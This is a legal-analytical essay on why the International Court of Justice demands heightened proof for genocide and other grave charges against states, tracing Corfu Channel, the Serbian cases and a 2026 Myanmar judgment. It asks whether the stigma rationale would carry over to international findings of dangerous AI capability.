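# Stigma as a reason for demanding stronger proof against states, and whether it applies to findings of dangerous AI capability

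## Standards of proof and the reasons for raising them

A standard of proof is how convinced a judge or other decision-maker must be before treating a disputed fact as established. International courts often raise that standard when one state accuses another of something very grave, such as genocide, aggression or fraud. In the best-known example, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has since a 2007 judgment required "fully conclusive" evidence before finding that a state committed genocide. One explanation for the higher standard, the stigma rationale, is that a finding of genocide condemns a state and damages its standing, much as a conviction does to a person, so a mistaken finding does unusual harm.

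If courts demand stronger proof because of stigma, that reason should not apply to findings that burden a state heavily but blame nobody. For example, an international body might one day find that an AI system can do something dangerous and that no one broke a rule, but still order the state to make its companies stop training it. How much proof that body should need depends partly on why courts have wanted strong proof elsewhere. Courts offer limited guidance on this. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, finds that the ICJ is inconsistent in the standards it applies and not very open about its reasons for choosing them.

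### Burden, standard and the usual ladder

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short, and it normally lies on whoever makes the allegation. The standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. A court can change one without changing the other, though lawyers sometimes confuse them.

English-speaking legal systems use a few standards of proof, which can be roughly ranked from least to most demanding. The probabilities in the table are scholars' interpretations of these standards, and judges rarely give a number.

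| Standard | What the decision-maker must think | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | There is a sound basis for believing the allegation, even if it may turn out false | Arrest warrants, commissions of inquiry | No agreed figure; can be below 0.5 |
| More likely than not (also "balance of probabilities" or "preponderance of the evidence") | The allegation is likelier to be true than false | Ordinary civil claims | Just above 0.5 |
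| Clear and convincing | The allegation is highly probable | More serious civil matters in the United States | No agreed figure; between the rows above and below |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt with a reason behind it remains | Criminal convictions | About 0.9 to 0.98 |

"Heightened proof" here means any standard above "more likely than not", whatever a tribunal calls it. Courts in continental Europe mostly ask whether the evidence has convinced the judge, and don't use a scale of named standards. The difference may matter less than it seems, since Bills cites empirical research that found broadly similar outcomes under both approaches.

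Neither the Statute nor the Rules of the ICJ contain a standard of proof, as Farnelli (2022) points out in *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof*. Nor can the Court borrow one as a "general principle of law" common to national systems, because those systems differ too much on the point. Farnelli concludes that the power to choose the standard is inherent in judging. Some members of the Court have found the results unsatisfactory, and in 2003 Judge Higgins urged her colleagues to make clear what standard they required for what sort of fact. The Court's judgments refer variously to "sufficient", "convincing" and "conclusive" evidence, and scholars disagree about how many standards these words represent. Farnelli treats most of them as different wordings of a few familiar standards, while Bills thinks that "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" mark two separate levels.

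### The Corfu Channel case

The idea that graver charges require more certain proof goes back to the first case the ICJ decided on the merits. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, all of a German type.

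In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain made several arguments to the International Court of Justice that Albania was responsible for the mines in the channel. It formally maintained that Albania had laid them itself, but it brought no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. Its main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Failing that, it argued that nobody could have mined the channel without the Albanian government knowing.

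The connivance charge rested largely on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik around 18 October. The judges took his testimony seriously enough to send experts to Sibenik. They declined to rule on whether he was telling the truth, because even what he had seen would not prove that those two ships laid the mines off the Albanian coast. They gave even less weight to what he had heard from other people. A charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state, they wrote, would require a degree of certainty that Britain's evidence had not reached. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, written by the Soviet judge, agreed with the other judges on this point, and who laid the mines remained unknown.

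Albania lost on the question of knowledge. The judges refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters, and they said that control over territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps the victim from getting direct evidence, they allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The court's experts thought that the minelayers would have needed two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout sites, and observers on the shore saw and heard it. The judges concluded that the Albanian government must have known about the minelaying. On the day of the explosions, the Albanian authorities also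 sent no warning, though they sighted the British squadron almost two hours before the first blast. Albania was therefore responsible for the damage and the deaths, and owed compensation.

The judgment does not really support the idea that the shameful charge required strict proof and the lesser one only ordinary proof. The inferences about Albania's knowledge also had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt", which is the language of criminal trials. The difference in the strength of the evidence could alone explain why one charge succeeded and the other failed. Even so, Krylov thought the majority had been too easily satisfied about knowledge. *Corfu Channel Case*, a case note, quotes his objection: "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities."

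The Corfu Channel case is weaker evidence for the stigma rationale than its fame suggests. The judges required more certainty for a graver charge but did not explain why. Bills plausibly reads the passage as caution in a case with high reputational stakes. But a finding of connivance would also have implicated Yugoslavia, which was not a party, and that was a reason for care that had little to do with Albania's reputation.

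### Why nobody can convict a state

At one point the International Court of Justice described the minelaying as a criminal act, although it had no power to try anyone for a crime. The court can find that a state breached an international obligation (a "wrongdoing finding") and decide the consequences, usually a duty to stop and make amends. Bills reports that Bohuslav Ečer, the judge Albania had chosen for the case, called the accusations "definitely criminal" in character in his dissent and reminded his colleagues that theirs was not a criminal court.

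For a time it looked as though international law might close this gap by recognising crimes of states. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, was working on rules of state responsibility, and in 1976 its members unanimously adopted draft Article 19. Their rapporteur, Roberto Ago, wrote the article and had proposed something similar in 1939. It divided wrongful acts into ordinary "delicts" and "international crimes", meaning breaches of obligations so essential to the international community that the community as a whole regards their breach as a crime. Aggression and genocide were standard examples. The Commission kept the article when it completed its first full draft in 1996, but by then opposition was strong.

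Critics objected mainly to the word "crime", which seemed to imply a system like domestic criminal law, with prosecutors, defined penalties and a court that could impose them on an unwilling defendant. None of these existed for states. It was also hard to say what punishing a state would mean, since the punishment would fall on a population that might have had no say in the act. Defenders replied that some wrongs injure everyone and should have consequences beyond the dispute between wrongdoer and victim.

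In *Premier rapport sur la responsabilité des Etats*, Crawford (1998), the new rapporteur, reopened the distinction and surveyed the existing law on the criminal responsibility of states. He recommended deleting Article 19, along with Articles 51 to 53 on the consequences of crimes. The International Law Commission's record of the debate includes support for that recommendation. It also includes a more conciliatory view that the gravest breaches could be treated as a matter for all states without making Article 19 a penal provision, and that its criminal overtones could be dropped without losing anything.

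The International Law Commission's final articles, adopted in 2001, do not mention crimes of states. Articles 40 and 41 deal instead with "serious breaches" of peremptory norms, the small set of rules that no state may contract out of. A breach counts as serious if it is gross or systematic. Such a breach carries extra consequences but no punishment. The consequences fall largely on other states, which must cooperate to end the breach and must not recognise the resulting situation or help to maintain it.

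This history explains why writers call the stigma "quasi-criminal". A state that loses a genocide case is not convicted or sentenced, but it suffers the public condemnation that comes with a conviction, and the court lacks a criminal court's safeguards for the accused. A higher standard of proof can make up for some of those missing safeguards. But criminal courts require near-certainty largely because they can send people to prison. States cannot be imprisoned, so the argument for applying the criminal standard to them relies heavily on condemnation alone.

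### Stigma, improbability and burden

Condemnation is one possible reason for wanting more proof, but there are others, and some may apply without the rest when a finding accuses no one. An example is a "capability finding", a decision that a system or programme can do something dangerous, with no statement that anyone broke a rule.

The stigma rationale is that stronger proof protects the state's standing. Bills counts political, reputational and diplomatic damage among the harms of a mistaken judgment at the ICJ. If a finding assigns no blame, this reason for requiring stronger proof should carry little or no weight, though the finding may still embarrass the government.

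The improbability rationale holds that grave wrongs are rare, so it takes more evidence to show that one occurred. This raises the amount of evidence needed to meet the standard of proof, but leaves the standard itself unchanged. Suppose a court must find a charge more likely true than false. If the charge starts out as an even bet, evidence that fits guilt slightly better than innocence is enough. If only one such charge in a hundred is true, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely under guilt as under innocence to meet the same standard. According to Bills, New Zealand's highest court took a related view in 2008, holding that the civil standard stays fixed while people naturally want stronger evidence for serious allegations. However, grave wrongs are not always rare, and English courts have rejected the idea that they must be. Removing blame does not by itself change how much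 evidence this rationale requires. For a capability finding, that amount depends on how common dangerous capabilities are among systems of the kind under examination, and if they were common, fairly modest evidence would be enough.

The burden rationale calls for stronger proof because of what the state stands to lose in freedom of action, money or security, whether or not it is blamed. "Burden" here has its everyday meaning, not the one in "burden of proof". An order to shut down a national programme imposes the same loss whether or not the body issuing it condemns the state. So if the burden stays the same, removing the blame does not weaken this reason for stronger proof.

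Genocide cases make it hard to tell why a court demands very strong proof, because several possible reasons apply at once. The charge is deeply shaming, most people would think it improbable of a given state before hearing the evidence, and losing may mean a large claim for reparations. The court could have any or all of these reasons in mind. Cases are more informative when losing would impose a heavy burden but little blame, or when the accusation is shaming but little else is at stake.

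### A formula for the threshold

A little decision theory shows how stigma and burden combine. Bills traces this way of thinking about proof to a 1968 article by Kaplan, who asked what each kind of mistaken judgment costs. Let *S* be the harm that stigma does to a wrongly accused state, *B* the burden that the finding wrongly places on it, and *H* the harm from a missed finding, where the allegation was true and the court failed to say so. If the probability that the allegation is true is *p*, a finding risks a loss of (1 − *p*) × (*S* + *B*), and declining to make one risks a loss of *p* × *H*. The finding is justified when the second figure is the larger, that is, when

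*p* > (*S* + *B*) / (*S* + *B* + *H*)

If wrongly finding against a party is as bad as wrongly clearing it, the threshold is a probability of 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, if we take it to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

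If *S* = 6, *B* = 3 and *H* = 1, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. Without the stigma (*S* = 0), it falls to 3/4, or 0.75. Stigma accounts for a good part of the demand for proof here, but a finding that carried no stigma would still need proof well above "more likely than not". The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the stigma of a genocide finding in units that could be added to the cost of a shutdown, and Bills doubts that the stakes in disputes between states can be formally balanced in this way.

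An allegation's improbability affects *p*, the probability that a court compares with the threshold, but not the threshold itself. The formula also leaves out how much evidence lies behind *p*. A probability of 0.9 based on one witness may fall sharply the next day, while the same figure based on ten independent sources probably will not.

A state that did commit genocide cannot fairly complain about the stigma, so it seems fair to count *S* only when the finding is wrong. But a state whose programme really is dangerous loses the programme even when the finding is right, so for a capability finding *H* has to be the harm of missing the danger minus the loss from a justified shutdown. *H* may still be very large, and the threshold is sensitive to it. If *H* is 3 instead of 1, the same *S* and *B* give a threshold of 0.75 with stigma and exactly 0.5 without it, so there is no case for heightened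 proof once the stigma is removed.

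## Serbia, 2007 and 2015: genocide charges and two levels of proof

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the same judges ruled in a single judgment on several accusations of different gravity that Bosnia and Herzegovina had made about the same massacre. This makes it easier to tell whether the charge explains a difference in the proof required. When two separate courts require different levels of proof, the judges, the parties or the evidence may also explain the difference.

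In July 1995 the army of the Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-proclaimed state, captured the town of Srebrenica in eastern Bosnia and killed the men of its Muslim community, most of them between 13 and 16 July. Serbia, then the larger part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had given that army military and financial support for years. Bosnia claimed that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty in which states undertake to prevent and punish genocide. The International Court of Justice (2007) first had to decide whether the treaty also forbids states to commit genocide themselves, since no article expressly forbids it. The judges held that it does, reasoning that it would be paradoxical if a state had to stop others from committing genocide but was free to commit it.

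### Four charges and two standards

Bosnia wanted the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of treaty. Serbia, using the language of the Corfu Channel case, asked for proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The judges chose a standard much closer to Serbia's. For the charges that Serbia had committed genocide or been complicit in it, they required evidence that was "fully conclusive". They had to be "fully convinced" both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia had taken part in it. For the charges that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish it, they required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

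| Charge | Standard | What Bosnia had to show about Serbia | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Its organs carried out the killings, or instructed, directed or controlled those who did | Rejected |
| Complicity in genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | It supplied aid while clearly aware that genocide was imminent or under way | Rejected |
| Failing to prevent genocide | High level of certainty | It knew or should have known of a serious risk, and manifestly failed to use its influence | Upheld |
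| Failing to punish genocide | High level of certainty | It did not cooperate fully with the tribunal trying the suspects | Upheld |

Bosnia lost on the two charges with the higher standard of proof and won on the two with the lower one, though the difference in standards probably doesn't explain most of that result.

On the charge of committing genocide, the judges found no evidence that the Serbian army took part in the massacre or that Serbia's leaders helped plan it. Long studies published in 2002 by a Dutch research institute and the United States Central Intelligence Agency did not implicate the Serbian authorities in the executions either. The evidence indicated that officers of the Bosnian Serb army's Main Staff made the decision without Serbian instructions. On that evidence, Bosnia would have lost even under the standard of proof it asked for. A looser rule of attribution might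 have helped it more. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court that tried individuals for crimes in these wars, had held that a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group under its "overall control", but the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operation.

Bosnia came closer to proving complicity. The judges had little doubt that the killers used resources that came from Serbia's aid. But Serbia was an accomplice only if its authorities knew, when they gave the aid, that the killers meant to destroy the group, and Bosnia had not established this "beyond any doubt". The officers had made their decision shortly before carrying it out, and nobody had conclusively shown that the authorities in Belgrade had learned of it. But the American general Wesley Clark testified at the ICTY that Slobodan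 Milošević, Serbia's president, had told him of warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Clark took this as a sign that Milošević had known a massacre was coming. Milošević denied saying it. The high standard is most likely to have mattered on this charge, because a court that asked only what was more likely than not might conceivably have found Serbia complicit.

Responsibility for failing to prevent genocide required much less knowledge. It was enough that Serbia was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the treaty. The Court had ordered it in 1993 to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, and on 14 July 1995 a European Union negotiator pressed Milošević to get the Red Cross and the United Nations refugee agency into Srebrenica. Serbia did not show that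 it had done anything to avert the killings. The difference in required knowledge proved decisive, as the judges had said it might, because the evidence about what Belgrade knew did not establish certainty that genocide was coming but amply showed a serious risk of it.

The judges used both standards for the prevention charge. A state can be liable for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. The judges applied the higher standard to whether it had occurred, and the lower one only to whether Serbia itself had failed to prevent it.

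The last charge concerned Mladić, whom the ICTY had indicted for genocide. The judges relied on "plentiful, and mutually corroborative" information that he had spent long periods in Serbia. According to press reports from April 2006, Serbia's foreign minister had said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić was living and had not told the authorities who could order his arrest. Serbia did not dispute the reports, and it had implicitly admitted that it did not cooperate with the ICTY before 2000. The judges found Serbia's failure to cooperate "sufficiently established", which sounds much milder than the standard they had announced.

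### Near-criminal proof for a civil wrong

Serbia had also tried to block the case by arguing that international law does not recognise criminal responsibility of states, pointing out that the International Law Commission had dropped the idea of state crimes. Bosnia agreed with the general point but said that it was alleging an ordinary breach of treaty. The judges accepted this answer, holding that the obligations at issue, and the responsibility for breaching them, were "not of a criminal nature". They also rejected Serbia's argument that a criminal court must first convict an individual. They observed that leaders who commit genocide may still control their country's police and courts, in which case nobody would be convicted.

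So the judges set aside criminal law's limits on who can be responsible and its requirement of a conviction, but kept a very similar standard of proof. Bosnia suggested that the special character of genocide might also justify a more flexible rule of attribution. The judges rejected this because attribution rules "do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act". They didn't explain why the nature of the act should affect the standard of proof but not the rule of attribution.

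Later that year Rosalyn Higgins, then the Court's president, told the legal committee of the United Nations General Assembly that the standard was "simply a comparable standard" to proof beyond reasonable doubt, expressed in wording better suited to a civil case. Giorgio Gaja, who sat in the later case between Croatia and Serbia, quotes her remark and agrees with it in *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja* (Gaja, 2015). He goes through the judgment's various phrases, including the one about a "high level of certainty", and concludes that the judges in substance applied the criminal standard. The judges never said how far apart their two levels of proof were, and if Gaja means his conclusion to cover the prevention and punishment charges too, the judgment may have contained only one level under two descriptions.

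One possible justification for requiring stronger proof is that the accusation comes from criminal law. *Where is my mind?*, an article on how a state can have genocidal intent, points out that the Court defines genocide by a state exactly as the treaty defines the crime for individuals. Someone must therefore have intended to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. This requirement is unusual, since a state can violate the laws of war or the ban on aggression without intending to. But the definition determines what a claimant has to prove, not how strong the proof must be. National courts often decide in civil proceedings whether someone committed fraud, which also requires a guilty state of mind, without adopting the criminal standard.

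### Croatia v. Serbia

The International Court of Justice had a chance to give the missing reason eight years later, in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2015). Croatia had sued in 1999 over attacks on its Croat population by the Yugoslav army and Serb forces between 1991 and 1995. Serbia counter-claimed over Operation Storm, the Croatian offensive of 1995, during and after which Serbs were killed or fled the Krajina region. The Court rejected both claims and, as in 2007, held no state responsible for committing genocide.

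The 2015 judgment discusses the standard of proof in three short paragraphs. The judges note that both sides accepted the 2007 standard, quote it, and say they will apply it again because the allegations are similar. That is a reason to treat the two cases consistently, but it doesn't explain why the standard was right in 2007. The 2007 judgment had cited only the Corfu Channel case, where the judges gave no reason either.

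Because the parties agreed on the standard, the judges did not have to answer any argument for a lower one. The agreement is also weak evidence that the standard is sound. Each state was both accuser and accused, so a high standard made its own claim harder to prove but also protected it from the other's. The judges found no genocide, so the lower standard for failing to prevent or punish it did not affect the outcome.

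The parties did argue about how to infer intent. Governments rarely write down a plan to destroy a people, so courts usually have to infer one from a pattern of conduct. In 2007 the judges had said that the pattern must be one that "could only point to" genocidal intent. Croatia called this test excessively restrictive and proposed one from the ICTY, under which intent must be the only *reasonable* inference. Serbia replied that the two tests meant the same thing, and the judges agreed, saying that reasonableness had been implicit in the 2007 test.

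Croatia's claim failed on this point. The judges accepted that Yugoslav and Serb forces had killed large numbers of Croats and caused serious bodily and mental harm, which are acts listed in the treaty, but not that an intent to destroy the group was the only reasonable explanation. Suppose a court thinks it 70 per cent likely that such a campaign aimed to destroy a group and 30 per cent likely that it aimed to drive the group out. The claimant has proved intent on the balance of probabilities, but probably loses under the Court's test because the other explanation is still reasonable.

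### Gaja's objection

Gaja accepted the judges' use of the 2007 criteria for similar events, but he thought they had adopted too much of the caution of criminal tribunals. Those tribunals have reasons to read the definition of genocide narrowly, because they construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The ICTY's appeal judges wrote that the stringent requirements for genocide guard against imposing convictions "lightly". These reasons do not automatically apply to a court that decides what one state owes another.

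A prosecutor at a criminal tribunal who doubts that the evidence shows genocide can instead charge crimes against humanity or war crimes, which overlap with genocide and are generally easier to prove. According to Gaja, this has sometimes led prosecutors to leave genocide out. The International Court of Justice had no such alternative in these two cases, because it had jurisdiction only over breaches of the Genocide Convention. In the Croatian case, Serbia acknowledged that armed groups had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity against Croats, though it denied that these were attributable to it. The court had no power to rule on those crimes, so Croatia won nothing when it failed to prove genocide.

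This casts doubt on one part of the 2015 reasoning. The International Court of Justice gave weight to the ICTY prosecutor's never having charged anyone with genocide in Croatia, even though those charged with other crimes included very senior political and military leaders. The lack of genocide charges is some evidence, and the judges did not treat it as decisive. But if prosecutors drop genocide charges partly because easier ones are available, the lack of such charges is a poor guide to whether a state committed genocide.

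Gaja adds that a state and the individuals acting for it can differ in intent. A soldier may want to destroy a group when his government does not. Or the conduct of many officials together may show a government policy of destroying a group, even though no single official's acts reveal that aim. A standard designed for judging one defendant at a time may suit the second situation poorly.

Gaja finds it hard to explain why the seriousness of a wrong should make responsibility for it harder to establish. He cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body that had refused to raise its standard of proof merely because a claim involved potentially criminal conduct. His objection counts against the stigma rationale because a graver charge increases the harm of leaving a true charge unproved as well as the harm of a mistaken condemnation. Victims of genocide have more at stake than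 victims of a broken trade agreement. The threshold formula gave 0.90 for a stigma of 6, a burden of 3 and a missed-finding harm of 1. If the missed-finding harm is 9, the threshold falls to 0.5. Gravity calls for heightened proof only if it adds more to the harm of a false finding than to the harm of a missed one, and neither judgment contains an argument that it does.

Gaja wanted states to be judged differently from individuals. He wrote that the difference "may not be very substantial", though it might give states a better chance of bringing genocide claims.

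### Stigma or improbability?

In *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity*, Bills (2023) interprets the two cases as showing strong concern for how a finding would affect the accused state. On this reading, the Court stressed the gravity of the allegations and the "high stigmatization" attached to genocide, and gave these consequences priority over other interests in the proceedings. It applied the "fully conclusive" standard to every element of genocide with little flexibility, even though intent is notoriously hard to prove. In doing so, it may have departed from its earlier cases on grave charges. The Court has never explained its rationale. Bills's later thesis places the cases in a wider pattern of judicial restraint when the stakes for states are high.

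The claim that the Court gave no rationale is plainly right. The emphasis on stigma is more of an interpretation, at least for the passages that set the standard, which refer to "exceptional gravity" and "seriousness" but do not mention stigma or reputation. Gravity could matter because it brings condemnation, or it could be shorthand for improbability, as some national courts have used it.

The improbability rationale explains part of the judges' approach. Forces that attack civilians often want to drive a population out, and the 2007 judgment distinguished this "ethnic cleansing" from an intent to destroy a group. If most such campaigns aim at expulsion, a court should be slow to infer genocide from killings alone. If one campaign in ten aims at destruction, for example, the evidence must be more than nine times as likely under that aim as under the alternative before destruction becomes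 the more likely explanation. To raise the probability to 0.95, the evidence must be 171 times as likely. The rarity of genocide accounts for a factor of nine, and the remaining factor of 19 comes from requiring near certainty, as judges do when they say they must be "fully convinced". That requirement needs a different justification, because the rarity of genocide doesn't determine how sure a court has to be.

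The failure-to-punish charge supports the same conclusion. It was not improbable that the government had failed to arrest a general whom members of its own intelligence services were protecting, especially since it had all but admitted to years of non-cooperation. The judges still said they would require a high level of certainty, and tied this to the seriousness of the allegation. If they meant this, improbability was not their reason. But the charge is only a weak test, because the evidence was largely undisputed and the judges had no visible difficulty applying the standard.

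Even if improbability is set aside, the burden rationale could still explain the different standards of proof. The International Court of Justice noted that Bosnia's request for full compensation for the damage and losses assumed that Serbia would be held responsible for committing genocide. Compensation for failing to prevent it would depend on showing, with sufficient certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had acted. The charge of committing genocide therefore exposed Serbia to a much larger compensation claim as well as greater stigma, and either would be a reason to set a lower standard for failing to prevent it. The failure-to-punish charge carried less financial risk, because Bosnia mainly wanted Serbia to hand over the suspects. The judges still said that this charge needed more than ordinary proof, which is the best support for the stigma rationale in either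 judgment.

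## Myanmar, 2026: the first finding that a state committed genocide

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. This was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges kept the demanding standard of proof from the two Serbian cases, and this time the claimant met it. The case shows how a claimant can meet that standard and what follows for the condemned state.

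The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim ethnic group. About 815,000 of them lived in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, before August 2017, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), an arbitration firm's summary of the judgment. On 25 August an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security outposts, and Myanmar launched what it called clearance operations the same day. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports that 392 villages were burned in whole or in part. The Gambia, which had suffered no injury of its own, sued Myanmar in 2019 under the Genocide Convention, relying on the interest all parties to the treaty have in seeing it obeyed.

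### Criminal language in a civil court

At the hearings in January 2026, Myanmar argued that the proceedings were not criminal but were not ordinary either. Because The Gambia was accusing it of responsibility for "the crime of genocide", Myanmar said, settled case law required what was effectively proof beyond reasonable doubt. Adnan, in *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ*, describes this position as a warning against using criminal rhetoric in a civil court without criminal standards of proof. Myanmar, which stood to be condemned, was in effect arguing that a claimant who wants the condemnation of the criminal law should have to meet its standard, which is close to the stigma rationale.

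The Gambia accepted in principle that it had to prove more than a claimant normally does. Courthouse News reported that in one of the final exchanges The Gambia's lawyer, Philippe Sands, said the remaining question was whether the Court was "fully convinced" that genocide had been committed. The Court used the same words in its 2007 judgment. This was the second genocide case in a row in which the parties largely agreed on the standard of proof.

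Questions from Judges Charlesworth and Hmoud helped make the difference between a state's responsibility and an individual's criminal responsibility a recurring theme of the hearings, mostly in connection with the standard of proof. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) traces Hmoud's question to Myanmar's argument that the difference mattered to all the criteria for proving genocide, including intent, and that the judges should therefore use the case law of criminal tribunals with discernment. Myanmar's call for caution because the case was not criminal is in tension with its demand for proof at the criminal level, which it justified by the criminal character of the accusation.

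Most of the dispute about evidence concerned a United Nations fact-finding mission that had investigated the violence. In 2007 the judges could rely on the ICTY, which had already tried individuals for Srebrenica, but no tribunal had tried individuals for the violence in Rakhine. The Gambia pointed out that the Court had given considerable authority to a report by the United Nations Secretary-General on the fall of Srebrenica, and asked it to treat the mission's work similarly. Myanmar answered that a report deserves no extra weight just because it comes from the United Nations, and that the judges should look at its sources, method, quality and access. Adnan, writing before the judgment, thought the Court's rules of proof were "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

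### Paragraph 80

The judges dealt with the standard of proof in one of the judgment's 646 paragraphs, paragraph 80. They affirmed that a finding of genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and that they must be more certain when the allegation is more serious. They applied the same standard to the related acts in Article III of the treaty, such as incitement and complicity. For the duties to prevent and punish genocide, they again required "a high level of certainty", so the two levels of proof set in 2007 still stand.

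Judge Charlesworth had invited the Court to take a different approach. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic understands her to regard "fully conclusive" proof as a requirement for genocide alone. He disagrees. From his reading of the case law, he thinks the same standard would apply to findings of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and he notes that the Court has never said it is limited to genocide. He also thinks the standard was in practice the criminal one, and that the judges avoided the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" because they associated them with a criminal trial.

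History supports Milanovic on the first point, since the Court's language about charges of exceptional gravity comes from the Corfu Channel case, which was about mines. But his view is still a prediction, because the Court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention in these three cases and has not had to say what proof of a war crime would require.

The disagreement bears on why the standard is high. If the standard applied only to genocide, the reason might be something peculiar to genocide, such as the rarity of an intent to destroy a people. But war crimes are not rare in wars, so if the judges would require near certainty for those too, improbability cannot be their reason, and stigma and burden are the main remaining candidates. Milanovic describes most of the Court's discussion of evidence as a restatement of orthodox positions, and the earlier judgments it restates give no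 reason for the standard.

### How the claim reached the standard

The fact-finding mission had used a much lower standard of proof than the judges, reporting what it had "reasonable grounds to believe". The judges said this called for some caution, but they found the mission's methods rigorous and the mission on the whole more credible than similar sources they had relied on before. They also gave considerable weight to a second United Nations body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind. They gave no weight to either body's legal conclusions and made their own findings of fact.

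A report prepared to a low standard of proof can help to meet a high one. The standard is the minimum certainty its writers needed to include a finding, and they may often have been much surer. Independent sources that agree can also support a conclusion that none could support alone. The judges checked the mission's reports against witness evidence, satellite images and other documents.

Myanmar had also made the evidence harder to get by denying investigators access and not looking properly into matters that only it could know about. As in the Corfu Channel case, the judges responded by drawing inferences more freely. Aceris Law notes that this did not reverse the burden of proof or require Myanmar to disprove genocide, but it must have made the claimant's task easier in practice. A high standard of proof gives an accused state a reason to hide evidence, and that reason is weaker if judges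 draw inferences more freely when it does.

Intent was again the hardest thing to prove. The judges kept the test that an intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference. They found that killings, serious bodily and mental harm, and measures to prevent births had all taken place with that intent, based on many factors considered together. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists these factors, including long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, forced displacement, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, the settlement of other people on the cleared land, sexual violence, and attacks on children.

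### The dissenters' complaint

According to Akin, the six dissenting judges thought the majority had not ruled out reasonable alternative explanations and had lowered the established threshold by relying on a large amount of contextual material. Discrimination, hate speech and displacement are not themselves acts of genocide under the treaty, and the objection is that the majority accepted evidence of them in place of proof of genocidal intent.

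A judge might hesitate to find genocide on these figures, because expulsion is the obvious rival explanation. Ten thousand deaths is roughly one in eighty of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, while about six in seven fled. Myanmar argued that the evidence fitted counter-insurgency, forcible displacement or collective punishment at least as well as genocide.

The majority concluded that none of these explanations reasonably accounted for the evidence as a whole. Conduct that is not itself genocidal can still be evidence of the purpose behind the killings. The Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said that attacks on fleeing civilians and the targeting of children and babies were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". Attacks on people who were already leaving also suggest that the aim was not merely expulsion. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* likewise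 argues that even a policy of ethnic cleansing would not explain what the judges found.

Combining weak evidence does not in itself lower a standard of proof. On the assumption used earlier for the Serbian cases, one such campaign in ten aims at destruction and the rest at expulsion. If a sign is three times as likely to appear when the aim is destruction, observing it raises the probability of that aim from 0.10 to only 0.25. Five such signs, if independent, raise it to about 0.96. But if three of the five are just as likely in a campaign of expulsion, they add nothing, and the probability reaches only 0.50. The strength of a long list of factors therefore depends on how well each one distinguishes the two aims.

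On this reasoning, the dissenters are right to doubt that some of the listed conduct shows an intent to destroy. A government that wanted the Rohingya gone but not destroyed would probably also have discriminated against them, spread hatred of them, burned their villages and settled others there. The attacks on people fleeing, the violence against children and the measures to prevent births are much better evidence of that intent, so the majority's case is about as strong as its findings on those three points.

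Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, thinks the judges agreed on the test and disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. In particular, they agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. An army can intend both to drive out most of a group and to destroy it, so proof that it intended expulsion does not clear the army of genocide. A claimant has to exclude expulsion without an intent to destroy, which is a narrower alternative than expulsion in general.

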